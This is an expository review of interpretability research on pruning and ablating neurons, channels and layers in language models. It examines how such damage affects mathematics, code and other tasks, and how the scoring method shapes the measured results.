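| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 → 92.6 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 50.6 |
| 20% | 85.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.1 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Removing 10% of the mathematics models' neurons lowered their scores by about 2 points. The small code model lost 15 points with only 5% removed, so even the neurons that respond least to a task can't always be removed without harm. With 35% removed, the larger models had lost 39% and 49% of their original scores and the smaller ones 73% and 89%, so none of the four came close to working with only 8% of its neurons.

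Selectivity measures a neuron's preference for a task, not its usefulness. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron with a mean activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on the other tasks can get the same low score as one with means of 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active on mathematics. Selective pruning removes both. Its scores therefore don't establish the largest number of neurons a model could lose, and a better ranking might allow more to be removed.

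Some of the damage had little to do with mathematics. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its responses fell into a repetitive loop or failed to stop. It often gave the right answer and then kept repeating symbols.

### Collapse after removing 10%

Reverse pruning did far more harm. The models were close to failure with 5% of neurons removed, and near 10% they scored zero and produced nonsense. Siam and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons holds critical information about the task. The subset is small as a share of the model, but 10% is still about 54,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter models.

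The collapse alone is weak evidence that those neurons are special, because removing enough of any model will ruin it. In another study, researchers removed nearly 10% of the units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at random, and its scores on four benchmarks fell to zero, although those units included parts of attention heads as well as neurons. To test whether the neurons are special, the collapse should be compared with the effect of randomly pruning the same number of neurons from the same model. Siam and colleagues report that random pruning always reduced performance more than selective pruning, but for the models' own tasks, their plots compare reverse pruning only with selective pruning.

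The other two tasks are a better test. Reverse pruning left the models' responses there relatively similar to those of the intact models, even at levels where scores on their own task were near zero. Selective pruning changed those responses the most. Removing different neurons thus harmed different tasks, as specificity requires. But the measure compares the general meaning of two responses without checking whether either is correct, so a model could lose a good deal of accuracy without a large drop in similarity. Siam and colleagues also left neighbouring skills out of the comparison, excluding code for the mathematics models and mathematics for the code models, because the two probably share machinery.

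Fine-tuning restored much of the performance lost to selective pruning. Siam and colleagues trained small additional matrices, a method called LoRA, for two passes through about 7,000 examples of the task. With 35% of neurons removed, scores rose by 16 to 29 points. This shows, as did Voita and colleagues' pruning of translation heads, that the remaining parts can learn to do the task. The intact model may still have used the parts that were removed. Siam and colleagues did not report fine-tuning the intact models for comparison, so some of the gains may be ones that extra training would also give an unpruned model. They also report no fine-tuning after reverse pruning, which would show whether the remaining 90% of neurons could learn mathematics again.

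After fine-tuning, the small code model did better on HumanEval with 10% or 15% of its neurons removed than with 5%. The differences are probably noise, because they amount to only three and four of the benchmark's 164 problems.

### A few units that break every task

Other researchers have looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model completely. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, call theirs keystone neurons. They count every row or column of most of the matrices in the attention and MLP blocks as a neuron, though "channel" is a clearer word. By their count, Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.2 million neurons, compared with 458,752 if only MLP neurons are counted.

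They find the set with four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and school problems in another language:

1. Let the model answer each prompt and average the absolute value of every channel over the tokens it generates.
2. Within each block, keep the channels with the highest averages for that prompt.
3. Keep only the channels that are on the list for all four prompts, and rank them.
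4. Zero more and more of them from the top until the model collapses.

The resulting sets usually contain less than 0.2% of the channels. The table shows how MMLU accuracy and perplexity on web text changed when Ji and colleagues removed the channels in these sets or the same number of random channels.

| Model | Channels in the set | MMLU: intact / random / set | Perplexity: intact / random / set |
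|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 62.7 / 60.4 / 0 | 9.7 / 13.3 / 1,939 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 71.3 / 70.6 / 0 | 11.8 / 11.8 / 522 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 82.1 / 82.4 / 0 | 15.7 / 17.2 / 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 | 47.7 / 45.8 / 0 | 69 / 501 / 521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 75.7 / 74.5 / 0 | 12.4 / 13.8 / 18,824 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 11,483 | 86.5 / 84.2 / 0 | 14.8 / 14.5 / 207 |

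Every model also scored zero on the benchmarks for mathematics, code and multilingual problems. The sets hardly depended on the choice of prompts. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of prompts, the sets overlapped by 74% to 97% on average, depending on the model. Removing the same number of channels with large weights did less harm. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, still scored 67.6% on MMLU.

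A model that had forgotten everything but could still name an option would score about 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gave a readable answer. Its knowledge may or may not have survived. The damaged Qwen3-8B could still predict ordinary text quite well. Its perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, which is lower than the 30.0 of the intact Qwen3-0.6B, a model that gets 53% on MMLU. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing random channels and removing the keystone set gave almost the same perplexity on web text, but the MMLU score was 45.8% after the random removal and zero after the keystone removal. Neither perplexity nor MMLU is enough on its own to judge how much a model has lost.

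### Three to 45 critical units

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found even smaller sets of units in 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked units by how much their values changed. Then they zeroed units from the top of the list until perplexity on the text reached ten times its original value.

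| Model | Units removed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Qin and colleagues tested the three models with 70 billion parameters or more on seven benchmarks, and every score fell to zero. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had originally scored 44% on both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and MATH, a set of competition problems. When asked for the capital of France, it now produced a string of backslashes. As in the keystone experiments, the zeros mainly show that the models stopped producing language. The study accepted MMLU-Pro answers only in one exact wording. It scored HumanEval by the share of responses that contained any code, and multilingual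 mathematics by signs of reasoning rather than correct answers.

The paper's percentages are hard to compare with those in other work because it counts more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 2.4 million MLP neurons. Most of the critical units are in the output of the down-projection, which would make them coordinates of an MLP block's output, not neurons in the usual sense. When Qin and colleagues zeroed values that feed into the neurons, the damage was much smaller. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked of these values raised perplexity from 13 to 498, while zeroing four critical units raised it to 387,000.

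Some models are less fragile. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zeroing 1,000 of the highest-ranked units did not raise perplexity a hundredfold. But searches in other kinds of model have also found that a few units can be critical. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that ablating four units was enough to cause collapse in one model that handles both images and text. Two were near the start of the model and two near the end, and they were the same whatever object the images showed.

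Qin and colleagues also removed every combination of the four critical units in two small Llama models.

| Critical units removed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

Each of the four units looks dispensable by itself, but the model needs at least one of them to work. A search that removes units one at a time would miss all four. Adding up their separate effects would miss them too, because in the smaller model those effects total less than 2 points of perplexity.

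### Missing information or a missing constant

Critical units may resemble the attention-sink head L0H31, which adds nearly the same vector on every input. If so, zeroing them would remove a constant vector that later layers depend on, rather than information about the text.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the residual stream. It removes the stream's first principal component, the direction in which the stream varies most, or replaces the value in that direction with its average for the same token position. The table gives the loss.

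| Model | Intact | Direction removed | Replaced with average for the position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing this direction raises perplexity from about 13 to 100. Replacing it with a value that depends only on the position undoes the whole increase, so the model doesn't need the direction to carry information about the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, substituting the average undoes about two thirds of the rise in loss, and the rest may reflect information that varies from text to text.

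An experiment by Qin and colleagues suggests that something similar is true of their critical units. They multiplied the units' values by different factors.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,000 | 21,900 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Reversing the sign of every value does far less harm than setting it to zero, which suggests that the size of the values matters more than their sign. In the normalisation step, 50 and −50 contribute equally to the divisor. If a unit supplies most of the stream's size at some position, zeroing it would greatly enlarge everything else there after normalisation, while reversing its sign would not.

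Qin and colleagues reject the idea that the units are merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors but not outliers, since an unusually large value is just as large at any precision. They also report exactly zero change in normalisation values in every layer. That seems implausible for the residual stream itself, given how much the output changes, and they may have measured the fixed weights of the normalisation step instead. Replacing each unit with its average for the position would test the outlier explanation directly.

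Ji and colleagues tried a similar replacement and got the opposite result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced the keystone channels' values with averages over a generated response, or with the values at the first generated token. All four benchmark scores were still zero, and they conclude that the model needs the channels' exact values at each token. This is evidence against a single constant per channel, but it doesn't rule out a constant for each position, which restored Llama-3.1-8B in the residual stream experiment. The large values may occur mainly at the start of the prompt, in which case an average over generated tokens would not preserve them.

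A weight's size is also a poor guide to whether it is critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that zeroing a few previously identified weights severely impairs OLMo models, but finds that removing the largest weights from Gemma-2-9B does no harm.

### How general units pass for task-specific ones

Suppose a researcher removes the 90 keystone channels of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tests the model only on competition mathematics. The intact model scores 49.6%, the model without those channels scores 0%, and the model without 90 random channels scores 48.6%. Necessity by Li and Subramani's formula is (48.6 − 0) / 49.6, or 0.98, more than twice the 0.44 for the five mathematics heads. On this evidence, the channels would look like the best mathematics components found so far.

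Removing the channels eliminates 100% of the model's original score on all four benchmarks, so the damage is not specific to mathematics. The loss is 49.6 points on mathematics and an average of 67.9 on general knowledge, multilingual problems and code, which gives a specificity gap of −18.3 points. The gap is negative only because the model started with a lower score on mathematics.

A search that uses only mathematics prompts would probably select keystone channels, since they are among the most active on every kind of prompt. Comparing mathematics with other tasks helps, but does not always exclude them. Ji and colleagues found that keystone channels combine high activations with low variability, and a standardised score such as selectivity favours channels with low variability.

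| Unit | Mean on mathematics | Mean on other tasks | Standard deviation | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50.0 | 49.5 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Specialised | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The steady unit is only 1% more active on mathematics, but it ranks higher, and zeroing it removes a value of 50 on every task. A few such units among thousands could cause most of the damage, as with the suspected outliers in the "language network" and the universal heads that Bair and colleagues filtered out.

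## Removing whole layers

In 2024, researchers removed a quarter or more of the layers from some language models, and scores on popular multiple-choice tests hardly changed. This was surprising because a layer includes all its attention heads and its MLP block, and zeroing just a few critical units can ruin a model. In later studies that had models write out their answers, removing a single layer could destroy most of a model's ability in mathematics.

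### Why a model still works without a layer

Deleting layer i removes the attention output aᵢ and the MLP output mᵢ from the running sum rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ. The next layer then receives rᵢ₋₁, which still contains everything the embedding and earlier layers have added. This is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and the MLP block in the layer at once.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that the final residual stream is a sum that includes a term from each layer. Deleting a layer removes its term, which would hardly matter if the terms were independent, but it also changes the input to all later layers. They predicted that deleting a layer would do little harm if its input and output were similar, and less harm late in the model, where fewer layers follow.

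*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives another reason why late layers are easier to remove. For the token being predicted, layers in the second half of the model depend very little on each other's computations, so deleting one of them mainly removes that layer's own contribution.

The last layer is an exception. In *ShortGPT* (2024), Men, Xu and colleagues deleted it from Llama-2-7B, and perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention heads raised perplexity to 7.65, and deleting only its MLP block raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this MLP block is effectively part of the step that turns the stream into scores for the next token.

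### Choosing the layers

The simplest experiment removes each layer in turn and measures the damage. That takes 32 tests for Llama-3.1-8B, but there are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 of its 32 layers. Researchers who want to remove several layers therefore use a shortcut instead of testing every combination.

| Method | Layers removed |
|---|---|
| Block Influence (Men and colleagues) | Those whose output is most similar to their input, adjacent or not |
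| Angular distance (Gromov and colleagues) | The run of n consecutive layers whose input and output are most similar |
| Reverse order | The deepest layers, sometimes sparing the last |
| Greedy search | The least harmful layer, then the least harmful of those left, and so on |

Some researchers also use Shapley values, which average a layer's effect over many combinations of removed layers.

Both similarity measures use the cosine of the angle between two residual streams, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Block Influence is

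BIᵢ = 1 − E[cos(rᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)]

where E is the average over tokens and texts. Angular distance is the angle itself as a fraction of 180 degrees, measured at the last token. In this invented example, an early and a late layer add the same vector to streams of different lengths.

| Layer | Input | Output | Cosine | Block Influence | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.25 |
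| Late | (20, 0) | (20, 2) | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The late layer looks almost redundant only because the residual stream vector is already long when it arrives there. Men and colleagues argue that this happens in real models because each layer normalises its input, which keeps its output about the same size while the stream grows as outputs accumulate. Their derivation covers untrained models, but they observed the same high similarity between a layer's input and output in trained ones.

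A small change of direction can still matter. If the model's next word depends on the second coordinate, deleting the late layer removes the information needed to predict that word. Neither similarity scores nor activation contrasts detect this.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. One measured how similar the layers' activations are. The other, a swap test, exchanged the positions of two layers and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing the layer chosen by similarity (layer 7) raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the layer chosen by the swap test (layer 17) raised it by only 2.5%. When each method chose three layers, perplexity rose by 24.3% with similarity and 10.2% with the swap test.

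Garcia also tried overwriting one layer with a copy of another. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen with this test did several times as much harm as removing those chosen by swapping layers' positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm was about the same. Which layers count as redundant therefore depends on the test, more so in some models than in others.

### Dropping the deeper layers

Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained the models briefly on web text to repair the join, a step they called healing. As they removed more layers, scores on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The fall came when they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing helped only modestly, so it was not the main reason scores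 stayed flat at first.

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" concluded that either training makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers store much of the model's knowledge. But its results also give reason not to call the deeper layers useless. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were removed. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so that format does not guarantee that scores will hold steady.

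Men and colleagues found similar warnings. They removed layers from a Llama-2-7B model whose weights had been stored at lower precision.

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 28 | 10.24 | 41.62 |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35 |

With nine layers removed, the model was about five times worse at predicting text by this measure, but its MMLU score was slightly higher. In the ordinary version of the model, the same amount of pruning lowered the MMLU score only from 45.39 to 43.96, but lowered the score on XSum, which asks for a short summary of a news article, from 19.40 to 0.67. The researchers speculated that errors accumulate when a model writes an answer, but they did not establish the cause.

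### One benchmark scored three ways

XSum and MMLU differ in both subject and format, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, kept the benchmark fixed. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and in the third, the model wrote text until it reached a final answer.

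Only the earliest layers seemed to matter when the evaluation compared probabilities, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in performance when the model had to write its answers. The questions were the same, so the scoring method must explain the difference. Some of the drop may come from badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge.

Song and colleagues also conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy at looking up a value by its key by as much as 80 points, while removing later layers made almost no difference. Accuracy on HellaSwag followed a similar pattern, falling by up to 30 points. These results are compatible with the immediate decline that Gromov and colleagues saw, because they removed whole blocks from a different model.

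The retrieval result is good evidence that no single later layer is necessary for this simple task, but weak evidence that retrieval takes place in the first layers. The first layers also contain the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found, so removing these layers can harm performance on almost any task.

Song and colleagues emphasise the middle and deep layers for reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B did particularly badly without layer 6, 23 or 35, and the worst drops exceeded 50 points. Within layer 35, removing certain single heads lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others lowered it only slightly. But in Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics depended most on shallow and middle layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between tasks than for a general rule that reasoning happens deep in the model.

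### Single layers that mathematics and code need

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on GSM8K, XSum and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more checks on each program. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and code, and the depth of these layers differed between models. Removing others, such as some early layers in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, had little effect.

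Removing a layer left summarisation largely stable, except where it made the text incoherent. But when Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned the models, Mistral kept only 4–11% of its original XSum score. Llama kept between 3% and 86%, depending on which layers they removed and what data they used for fine-tuning.

The code errors are informative because a computer can sort them by type. Without layer 23, Qwen often closed a square bracket with a round one or left brackets unbalanced, so its programs could fail even when the idea behind them was right.

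### Critical layers before and after post-training

An overlapping group of researchers, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), studied how such layers arise in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They compared four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: a base model trained only to predict text, and three models trained further, one to follow instructions, one to imitate a stronger model's answers, and one to solve problems by reinforcement learning.

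Nepal and colleagues zeroed each layer in turn and tested the models on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and 500 competition problems. Accuracy fell most, by 60–80%, without layer 23 in the Qwen models and without layer 15 or 18 in the Llama models. The same layers mattered most in all four versions and at every level of difficulty.

This is convincing evidence that the important layers are in place before post-training and usually remain important afterwards. It doesn't show when they emerge, because the researchers tested only finished base models, not earlier checkpoints. The persistence is less surprising given that post-training starts from the base model's weights and may change them only slightly.

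Testing every layer provides a control, because each critical layer can be compared with others of the same type. The test for specificity used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which measures factual recall. Apart from a few layers at the ends of the model, even the most harmful removals lowered the score by only 10–30%. Mathematics therefore depends more on particular layers than trivia does. But a trivia answer needs only a few correct words, while a mathematics answer needs a series of correct steps, so the difference may partly reflect answer length.

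A layer is a large component, and the parts that matter differ between critical layers. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP block did almost as much harm as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention heads did little. In layer 15, both contributed. This is consistent with Bair and colleagues' finding that layer 15 contains one of two mathematics heads. The other is in layer 16, which Nepal and colleagues do not identify as critical.

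Nepal and colleagues also grouped tokens by the similarity of their residual streams, an analysis they treat as exploratory because it used one long prompt for each subject. On mathematics, the groups near the critical layers differed most from those in the first layer, but on trivia the groups changed little.

### A layer that looks both dispensable and essential

When Song and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU by comparing probabilities, performance fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed, so layer 23 looked dispensable. But layer 23 is one of the three most important layers on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working.

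Nepal and colleagues published an answer that shows how such a failure can unfold. The base version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave it after its layer 23 was removed. This is a different model, with 28 layers instead of 36, so the shared layer number is a coincidence. The problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes.

| Step | Intact model | Without layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
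| Pages per minute | 8 / 20 = 0.4 | 8 / 20 = 0.4 |
| Minutes for 120 pages | 120 / 0.4 = 300 | 120 / 0.4 = 2,400 |
| Hours | 300 / 60 = 5 | 2,400 / 60 = 30 |

The damaged model still writes fluently and plans the solution correctly. Its first mistake is in the second step. The third step starts from that wrong number and adds a division error, since 2,400 / 60 is 40. In a multiple-choice test scored by probabilities, the model writes no intermediate steps, so no earlier mistake can carry over into its answer.

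Suppose deleting a layer raises the chance of a fatal error at each token from 0.1% to 1%, and errors are independent. These small chances can add up quickly over many tokens.

| Length of answer | Chance of no error, intact | Chance of no error, layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 tokens | 90% | 37% |
| 300 tokens | 74% | 5% |

The layer appears to contribute less than one point on a one-token answer but appears essential on a 300-token answer. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real models can sometimes correct a mistake and many wrong words are harmless.

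Measured results can be just as lopsided. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the attention heads or the MLP blocks from eight layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Removed from eight layers | MMLU | Average of five multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Average of five written-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.1 | 69.3 | 48.4 | 22.3 |
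| Attention heads | 62.0 | 69.8 | 36.2 | 13.2 |
| MLP blocks | 59.1 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Removing the eight MLP blocks lowers the MMLU score by 3 points but reduces the GSM8K score to zero, so testing only on MMLU would understate how much the model depends on them.

The number of possible answers also matters. In a four-option multiple-choice test, the right answer only has to score higher than three others, but when a model writes its answer, the right token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this by pruning half the weights of Qwen3-8B, rather than whole layers, and asking it the same questions in both formats. For about 28% of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both ways, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but could no longer write it.

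For these questions, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth. For instance, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the pruned model wrote "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427", but it still picked the correct date from a list. Most of the correct answers could still be obtained by sampling. When Wen and colleagues drew ten answers per question at random, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% before pruning to 56.3% after.

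A further explanation, from He and colleagues, is that the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, can turn a small change in the logits into a large change in the probabilities. This can matter when a model samples its words at random. But softmax never changes the ranking of the tokens, so it cannot explain failures when the model always picks the most probable one. The number of competing tokens and the accumulation of errors explain those failures better.

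### Failures that begin with the first token

Accumulated errors also explain only part of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, which was always a single digit. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially lowered accuracy, even though the model wrote out no steps in which errors could build up. The layers whose removal lowered accuracy roughly matched those that mattered on GSM8K. Some layers are therefore needed for arithmetic itself, and long answers make the damage from removing them worse.

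An experiment by Gromov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its MMLU score stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, as it had without the reasoning, while its GSM8K score declined immediately. So writing many tokens was not enough to cause a collapse. Small mistakes may do less damage in a chain of reasoning about facts than in a chain of arithmetic.

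Removing layers can also make a model repeat itself. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 30 competition problems that can require thousands of tokens of reasoning. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated some 30-token sequence at least ten times. When they removed layers chosen by Block Influence, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% with one layer gone and to 100% with two. In their introduction they describe a collapse after removing one layer, but in their detailed results the model remained fairly capable at that point and failed badly with two or three layers gone.

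Fine-tuning almost eliminated these loops without restoring the original accuracy, so they seem to be as much a symptom of the damage as a cause of the lost accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues also saw mathematics scores drop sharply where the text remained fluent. In Mistral, by contrast, removing layer 24 made the output ramble on after a valid answer but did not lower the scores.

They then removed a quarter of the layers and retrained all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K training problems, to test how much of the lost performance this would restore.

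| Model | Intact GSM8K score | Layers removed | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

After training aimed directly at the test, the remaining layers relearned much of the task in two of the models, but none of the models recovered fully. Far more training may not be enough either. The developers of a published version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers trained it on about 94 billion tokens after the removal, but it scored 13% on the single-digit sums, against 58% for the original and about 10% for guessing. They reported better results on other tests after further stages of training.

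## Damaging one task's units and testing other tasks

As the keystone channels show, a model can depend on a component for mathematics even if that component isn't specialised for it. To look for specialisation, researchers select components for several tasks, remove one task's components at a time and test the model on all the tasks.

Two large studies from 2026 used this design, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Han and colleagues conclude that language models are modular, with different neurons for different kinds of thinking. Li and Subramani found no type of circuit that was both specific to its task and stable across the task's examples.

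### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists look for a pattern called a double dissociation, in which damage to set A harms task A but not task B, and damage to set B harms task B but not task A. The accuracies below are invented.

| Units removed | Addition | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| Addition set | 40% | 93% |
| Agreement set | 88% | 60% |

If removing the units identified for addition ruins addition but leaves subject-verb agreement intact, that is only a single dissociation. It doesn't establish that the units are specific to addition, because addition may simply be the more fragile task. Both tasks could rely on one shared resource, and if addition needs more of it, slight damage could ruin addition alone. Testing more tasks can also show that the damage is less specific than it first appears. Removing head L1H31 from Llama-3.1-8B ruined performance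 on math word problems (GSM8K) and barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), but it also ruined performance on code, so the effect was not limited to math.

Removing the agreement set rules out this explanation. If both tasks depended only on a shared resource, and accuracy on both fell as damage to it increased, then whichever removal did more damage would leave both tasks less accurate. But addition accuracy is lower without the addition set (40%) than without the agreement set (88%), while agreement accuracy is lower without the agreement set (60%) than without the addition set (93%). The tasks must therefore depend on at least partly different things.

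Crossed deficits do not prove that two tasks rely on separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging a small network that had no separate modules. Disabling the transistors that were each needed for only one console game in Jonas and Kording's study could also produce crossed deficits.

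### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four domains, each chosen because it corresponds to a different network in the human brain. Physical reasoning includes judging whether an object floats or sinks, and social reasoning includes judging how someone feels after losing a competition. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs. They concede that many of the tasks have never been tested in the brain, so the grouping is partly an assumption.

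Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, the study kept only the pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. It scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt, added up the scores over all pairs and selected the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model.

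Han and colleagues then ran the model on a second task, replacing the activations of the first task's neurons with the values those neurons took on the other prompt in the second task's pair. They did not test any set of neurons on the task used to select it, because harm there would be unsurprising. This left 2,070 combinations of a neuron set and a task.

Removing neurons that matter for one task lowered accuracy on another by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The cross-domain test is a stricter control than removing random neurons, because the removed neurons all matter for some task.

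| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons replaced, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons replaced, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons replaced, tasks in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separate from the other domains. The evidence that social reasoning is separate is weak, because neither of its comparisons with other domains was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

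The average of 25.9 also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1. Some combinations also pair nearly identical tasks. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and its noun, and eight of the formal tasks are sums with two or three numbers, in digits or in words. If damaging the neurons for sums in digits also impairs sums in words, that is evidence for arithmetic neurons but not yet for formal reasoning neurons. However, arithmetic and code tasks shared more neurons with each other than tasks from different domains did.

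The study measured this sharing with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. At those rates, two lists of 2,000 neurons would share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random lists of that size from a model with 2 million neurons would share about 2, so the domains are distinct but far from completely separate.

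Specificity also depends on how many neurons the researchers select. The table shows the loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons selected | Same domain | Other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

### Misleading a model or depriving it

Counterfactual ablation gives the model information that points to the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation, which only remove information. The table gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain.

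| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Most of the harm in the main experiment therefore comes from steering the model towards wrong answers. The neurons can strongly influence its answers, but it can usually do the task without the top 0.1% of them.

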